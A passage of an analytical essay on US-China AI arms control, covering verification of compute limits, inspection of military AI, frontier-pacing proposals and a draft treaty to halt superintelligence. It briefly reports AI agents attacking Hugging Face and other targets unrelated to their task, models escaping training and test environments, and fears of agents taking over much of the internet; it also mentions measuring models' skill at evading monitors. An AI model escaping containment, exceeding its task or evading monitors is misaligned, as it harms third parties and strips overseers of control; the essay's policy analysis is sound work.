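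Stokes and Remler expect critics to call such talks a concession, and reply that governments can also use a channel to send threats and firm messages. They take more seriously the worry that an agreement would bind the United States more than China, given what happened to the 2015 cyber pledge. They answer that American diplomats can speak with confidence because their government already has a settled policy on military AI. That answer is weaker now than it was in May. In June Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and ordered a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The new version has not appeared, so an American negotiator would have trouble explaining the policy.

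*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, accepts crisis channels but warns that talks can drift towards enforceable limits on American companies. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped battleship fleets in 1922, also began with talks. There is little sign of this so far. The September text imposes no limits, and Kratsios has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". For now, the more likely failure is that an American official sends the first alert and nobody in Beijing has the authority to reply.

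## What limits could be checked, and by what means

If the two governments made a stronger promise than those made in Lima and Shenzhen, each would want to know whether the other was keeping it, and the incident channel would not provide that information. The more a rival could gain by cheating before anyone noticed, the better the information would have to be.

### How soon a breach must come to light

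In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state gets a payoff of *T* = 5 by racing while its rival holds back, *R* = 3 if both hold back and *P* = 1 if both race. Suppose the two states play this game indefinitely, and each values a payoff in the next period at *d* times the same payoff now. A state that cheats gets *T* for *k* periods, until its rival finds out. The rival then races in every later period, and both get *P*.

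The first *k* periods carry a share 1 − *d*ᵏ of the total weight, and all later periods carry *d*ᵏ. Cheating is therefore worth *T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *P* × *d*ᵏ per period on average, while keeping the agreement is worth *R*. Restraint holds if

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 1/2. If *d* is 0.9, *d*ᵏ is 0.53 for a delay of six periods and 0.48 for seven, so a state gains nothing by cheating if its rival will find out within six periods. If a decisive lead made cheating worth 9 instead of 5, the right-hand side would rise to 3/4, and the rival would have to find out within two periods to remove the gain from cheating.

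Real inspectors would probably have some chance of finding a breach in each period, rather than always finding it after a fixed delay. If that chance is *q*, restraint holds when *q* is at least (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*)/(*d*(*R* − *P*)). That minimum is about 11 percent with the original payoffs and 33 percent if cheating is worth 9. Verification can therefore deter cheating even if it misses most breaches in any one period. But if inspectors raised false alarms in 2 percent of months, and each one ended the agreement, it would have only about an even chance of lasting three years.

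### Why human control of weapons is hard to inspect

Because an army can secretly change a drone's approval setting, an inspector would need to see the drone's program, proof that the drones in the field run it, and the orders their operators follow. The same material would show how the drone recognises a tank, what makes it abort an attack and which radio signals it relies on. An enemy could use this information to fool or jam the drone.

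The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected country easier to attack, and often no level of inspection does both. They found that this problem had undermined arms control between the world wars, during the Cold War and in Iraq after the Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear inspectors, because American intelligence used the UN's inspection work to eavesdrop on his security services.

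Military software is especially poorly suited to inspection because a rival who reads a weapon's code learns how to defeat the weapon, whereas a rival who counts missile silos learns very little about how to defeat the missiles.

Sealed records could avoid part of the problem. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces record each attack, including who authorised it, and give an outside body only a hash of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. If another country challenged a strike, the attacker could release that one record, and anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that it had not been altered.

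Such a record proves that somebody pressed a button, but not that the person had time to think. A record of the strike on the school in Minab might have looked normal. The attacker could also refuse to open an embarrassing record, though the other side would learn something from the refusal.

Armies can also learn a little about how much control people keep over each other's weapons by observing combat and exercises. If a drone keeps choosing new targets after jammers have cut its radio link, no person is approving them then. But a commander may have approved the area in advance, and this evidence is available only in a war. In peacetime, officers could watch each other's exercises, as European countries have done since the Cold War, and count how many people review a target list, though the hosts would naturally show them a well-staffed headquarters.

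### Why large training runs are easier to find

A government can hide a computer program from its rival much more easily than it can hide the chips and power supply needed for a large training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 30,000 H100 chips for three months, with each running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed. Together with cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 42 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes. The chips alone would cost around $900 million, and only a few companies could have made them.

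This advantage shrinks as training methods improve. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. Biden's 2023 order used 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for reporting a training run, and California's 2025 law uses the same figure. A treaty with that limit would not have restricted most of the Claude models released that year.

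Setting the limit lower would mean watching many more buildings. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 300 H100s for three months. Those would fit in an ordinary commercial building and draw about 400 kilowatts, too little to stand out in satellite images.

### The proposed layers of verification

Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, set out the basic scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. It has three parts:

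1. Every large AI chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including data, settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors can repeat a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether they produce the claimed weights, and match those weights to the fingerprints.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large unregistered stock.

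Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the registered chips. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a country's registered chips, checking 300 at random would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was involved. This method cannot detect chips that are not on the register.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues developed the idea into six layers: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself. The scheme uses satellite images only as a supplement. The table lists the layers alongside the simpler tools they would need.

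| Means | What it could detect | How ready it is | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips missing from the declared stock | Makers have sales records, but the two countries share no register | Smuggling, false buyers, secret factories |
| Location check | A chip in the wrong country | Simple versions exist | The chip may serve a distant user, or its owner may unplug it |
| Security features in chips | Work that the owner did not declare | Basic features are common, but versions fit for a treaty are not | Back doors, older chips without the features |
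| Taps on cables between chips | Data traffic that does not match the declared work | Needs development | Tampering, theft of models |
| Power meters and repeated runs | Chip time that nobody can account for | Unsolved technical problems | Fake or deliberately wasteful programs |
| Inspections on site | Extra machines, disabled monitors | Long practised with nuclear plants and missiles | Inspectors see only sites they know about |
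| Satellites | New buildings, cooling plant, power lines | In use | They cannot see what chips compute |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false records | Could start soonest | Fear, loyalty, very small teams |
| National intelligence | Any of these | In use | A government may not want to reveal how it knows |

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it is not in mainland China. But a Chinese company may still be using it over the internet. When Chinese officials talk about back doors, they fear chips that report their position to an American server, just as Americans would fear a Huawei chip that reported to Beijing.

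Power meters can help inspectors detect undeclared computing. Suppose a data centre draws 42 megawatts all month, and inspectors rerun parts of its declared jobs on a small computer that both countries guard. If the declared jobs explain only 35 megawatts, the operator has to account for the other seven. A cheat could understate the efficiency of an honest job and use the spare power for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved engineering problems.

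Staff are harder to deceive than meters, but they can be frightened into silence. If 200 engineers know about a forbidden project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 87 percent. With 20 engineers, it is 18 percent. The individual chance may be far below 1 percent in a country that treats such reports as treason. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its huge staff.

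Interviews can cover loosely worded commitments that no sensor could measure, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). An interviewer could ask targeting staff how long they spend on each file and what happens to people who refuse one. The answers would reveal more about human control than an inspection of the software, but neither the US nor the Chinese military is likely to volunteer its staff for interviews.

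Layers can make up for one another's weaknesses. Three layers that each had a 5 percent chance of exposing a breach in a month would together have a 14 percent chance, above the 11 percent that the original payoffs require. This holds only if the layers are independent, and a state that controlled a data centre's guards, engineers and electricity supply might defeat all three at once.

Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but that cheats could probably evade the technical layers of verification until much more research is done. In a first trial, American and Chinese engineers could test a monitoring tap on a few dozen old chips running a published model, without exposing secrets. The legal obstacles to such a trial look smaller than the political ones.

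### A friendly inspection in San Francisco

Confidentiality can hamper outside checks even when no foreign government is involved. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but could remove non-public information from the published findings. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

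Anthropic faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe even though it had invited these inspectors, who work in the same country and have no interest in beating it. It would have far more to lose by admitting a Chinese team, and the US government would presumably forbid it. The arrangement also offers a partial solution, because outsiders can at least learn the conclusions of someone who has seen the evidence. If both governments could find an evaluator they trusted, it could do the same for a treaty.

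### What the stronger arrangements would require

Proposals for a stronger deal range from narrow bans to a halt in the development of superintelligence.

| Arrangement | What someone would measure | What the United States would give up | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI cyberattacks on civilian systems | Break-ins, and how quickly each side answers requests for help | Some uses of its lead in hacking models | Some spying, and its tolerance of useful hackers |
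| Tests for help with biological weapons before a model's release | Results on an agreed set of tests | Secrecy about some of its most sensitive tests | Free release of weights that fail the tests |
| Human control throughout nuclear command | Published orders, staffing, perhaps demonstrations | Freedom to automate warning and planning | The same freedom, and some secrecy about a smaller arsenal |
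| Pacing the frontier | Safety practices and the speed of research, from inside the companies | Some of its pace and income | A chance to catch up, and secrecy inside its companies |
| Agreed limits on capability | Test scores and safeguards | Models it could otherwise have first | Freedom to go past the limit later |
| A halt to superintelligence | All large groups of chips, and some research | Its lead and much of its investment | Its aim of leading the world by 2030 |

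### Narrow deals on shared dangers

An agreement on biological misuse probably has the best prospects. Neither government gains if a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a pathogen, so the payoffs look more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. Baker and colleagues give the example of a similar rule requiring developers to test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Inspectors would need the actual model, because a developer could show them a less harmful version. The rule would also burden China more, since more of its companies publish their model weights.

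Limits on cyberattacks are less promising. Both countries use hacking for espionage, and their officials never agreed on what counted as a breach of the 2015 pledge on commercial secrets. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments by fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Elly Rostoum said that any teeth the agreement once had were "pretty much gone now". A ban on attacking hospitals and power stations might work better than another such pledge, because investigators can usually tell what kind of network was hacked. They would still have to prove who sent the hacker and whether a government was responsible.

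Extending the Lima sentence to warning and planning systems would close its largest gap, but these are also the systems that would be most dangerous for the two countries to open to inspection. A realistic version might have each side describe, in general terms, which steps a person must confirm. Experts could then discuss how the system would handle a false alarm like Petrov's without revealing where the sensors are.

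### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI progress. AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a group like that could take over much of the internet if its capabilities grew and its behaviour did not improve.

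His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

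The first step makes it possible to verify the other two. Amodei compares it to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House had recommended similar steps to the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. The essay also calls for a law with risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people in charge.

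Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three quantities that evaluators could measure: how much of a company's research AI does by itself, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last is the easiest to check from outside, because meter readings and chip records can expose a false report. The share of research done by AI is much less clearly defined. If a person suggests an experiment and a model designs, runs and interprets it, two honest evaluators could easily reach different figures.

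Coordinated pacing would be difficult for China to accept because, according to the first essay, it would protect "the United States' lead in AI". Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to Beijing. A Chinese official could read the offer as a request to let in inspectors, accept a slower pace and stay behind. In return, China would get safer American models, which would have some value because a runaway model could attack Chinese networks too.

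The United States could begin pacing AI without China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as deliberately influencing when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country. It argues, much as tilmanr and Schaeffer do, that pacing in the United States would also slow China. Washington could then move first, as Bush did with nuclear weapons in 1991, without losing its entire lead. But this would slow China without its agreement, which would do little to reassure Beijing about American motives.

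There are also domestic objections. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A leader does gain from a rule that slows everyone equally. That is a good reason to have someone else write the rule, but it is weak evidence on whether a slower pace would be safer.

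### Altman and Brockman's moving limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. They could raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improved, but each increase would require proof of adequate safeguards. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what the models do.

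Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, and what would happen if one did not. OpenAI offered some evidence of sincerity by saying that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. In Fearon's terms this is a sunk cost, though a company also has selfish reasons to stop a system that is breaking out.

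OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means, roughly, that the model's prediction of the next word fragment is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely ones. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Both fall as models improve. They describe a model after pretraining, when it learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives rewards.

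Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures four days later and welcomed the idea of shared measures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but found three faults with it as a limit. It does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test. And a cap could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be riskier. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures that illustrate the first fault:

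| Model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Each company also measures loss with its own software, so only the trends in the two sets of figures can be compared, not the levels.

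An agreement between governments would make all this harder. Both countries would have to use the same test passages and keep them secret from every developer, because a model scores well on text it has already seen. The tester would also need the model as it was straight after pretraining, a version that companies guard closely and seldom release. An inspector monitoring the chips could also mistake much of reinforcement learning for a model answering customers, because this training consists largely of the model producing answers that another program grades.

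Kaplan favours combining several measures, such as general capability, skill at evading monitors and how much AI accelerates AI research. A combination would be harder to game than a single number. It would also give two suspicious governments more to argue about, since a model might pass two tests and fail the third.

### Treaties to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Members would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored site. By the same arithmetic as before, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit,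 so a small hidden cluster would be of little use to anyone trying to cheat.

A ban on almost all large training is easier to verify than pacing because it leaves inspectors fewer fine distinctions to make. People could go on using existing models, but both countries would have to stop their leading companies from training new ones like them. By Epoch AI's estimates, Qwen3-Max took 15 times the training compute the limit allows, and Grok 4 took 500 times. The draft treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Without that ban, better algorithms could make the limit worthless. But an algorithm can exist in one researcher's notebook, and inspectors could find it there only through interviews, informers or spies.

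A halt might need almost no enforcement if both governments believed that superintelligence is a danger they cannot manage alone, because they would have less to gain by winning. If one of them secretly thought it could control the result, it would have an enormous incentive to cheat, and cheating would have to be detected almost immediately to meet the condition at the start of this section.

### The reactions in Washington and Beijing

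Pressure for a slowdown has come mostly from inside the AI companies. In July 2026, 1,134 of their employees signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics called them naive about China and accused them of trying to capture the regulators, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The critics also asked why the industry did not stop if it wanted to. One answer is that developers may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that stopped alone would lose the market to its competitors.

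Trump dismissed the calls in September, saying that "very negative forces" had exaggerated the dangers, as Lewis and colleagues report. The week before Xi's visit, Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, found that neither leader seemed interested in a slowdown and that both might be hostile to it. However, the administration has not opposed all checks. It set up a review of new models before release, which the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes as only nominally voluntary. It seems to object to slowing down and to letting foreigners have a say.

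Chinese state media answered Amodei's warnings about Chinese dominance by accusing him of using a "Cold War playbook". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, also warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). In July Xi called for AI to remain under human control and, in the same remarks, opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Chinese officials have seen Washington justify blacklists and chip controls on security grounds, so they have some reason to expect it to use safety in the same way.

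Verification could make this fear worse. A register of chips would show Washington where China's computing power is, and taps on the cables could reveal how Chinese developers manage with fewer chips. Americans, in turn, would worry about Chinese theft. Any inspection system would therefore need to limit what inspectors can take away, and China would probably want some relief from export controls before it let them in. Thorbecke argues against trading chips for safety because the risks cross borders. But if only one side makes concessions, it has little reason to accept an agreement, however sensible the aim.

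Beijing could do more to show that its concern is serious. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any model over the previous year, according to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke cites. Publishing such results would reveal few secrets and require no treaty. However, the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026.

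### Whether analysts expect more

Most of CEPA's fellows expected very little from Xi's September visit. Kevin Allison saw no realistic path to an AI agreement and thought the best outcome would be a working group, a hotline or a framework for later talks. He argued that the two governments mean different things by risk, and that Beijing cares above all about protecting the Party. James Lewis expected each side to seek concessions while making as few as possible. Emily Otto was more hopeful, because neither country wants an AI it cannot control. She wanted the United States to start by banning its companies from fully automating AI research.

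Other institutions were more open to the possibility of progress. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises against ruling out that they might. The German Marshall Fund thought expectations should be low but not zero, since talks could prepare for serious coordination later. It pointed to a series of escapes from test environments that summer by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot. Because Moonshot is Chinese, its model's escape makes it harder for Beijing to treat loss of control as an American problem.

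These forecasts differ more in tone than in substance. Four days after CEPA published its comments, the two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel, roughly what Allison had called the best case and what the German Marshall Fund had recommended. The main disagreement is over whether such arrangements lead to further agreement. Sceptics can cite the Geneva talks of 2024, which stopped after one round. For the optimists to be right, some later event would have to change what the two governments want.

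A serious accident might push the two governments to cooperate quickly. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to rapid cooperation, even between rivals. But sensors, trusted computers and chip features take years to design and test. If an accident in 2027 frightened both presidents into wanting a limit, their negotiators would have to rely mainly on satellites, spies, interviews and whatever the companies were willing to show them.
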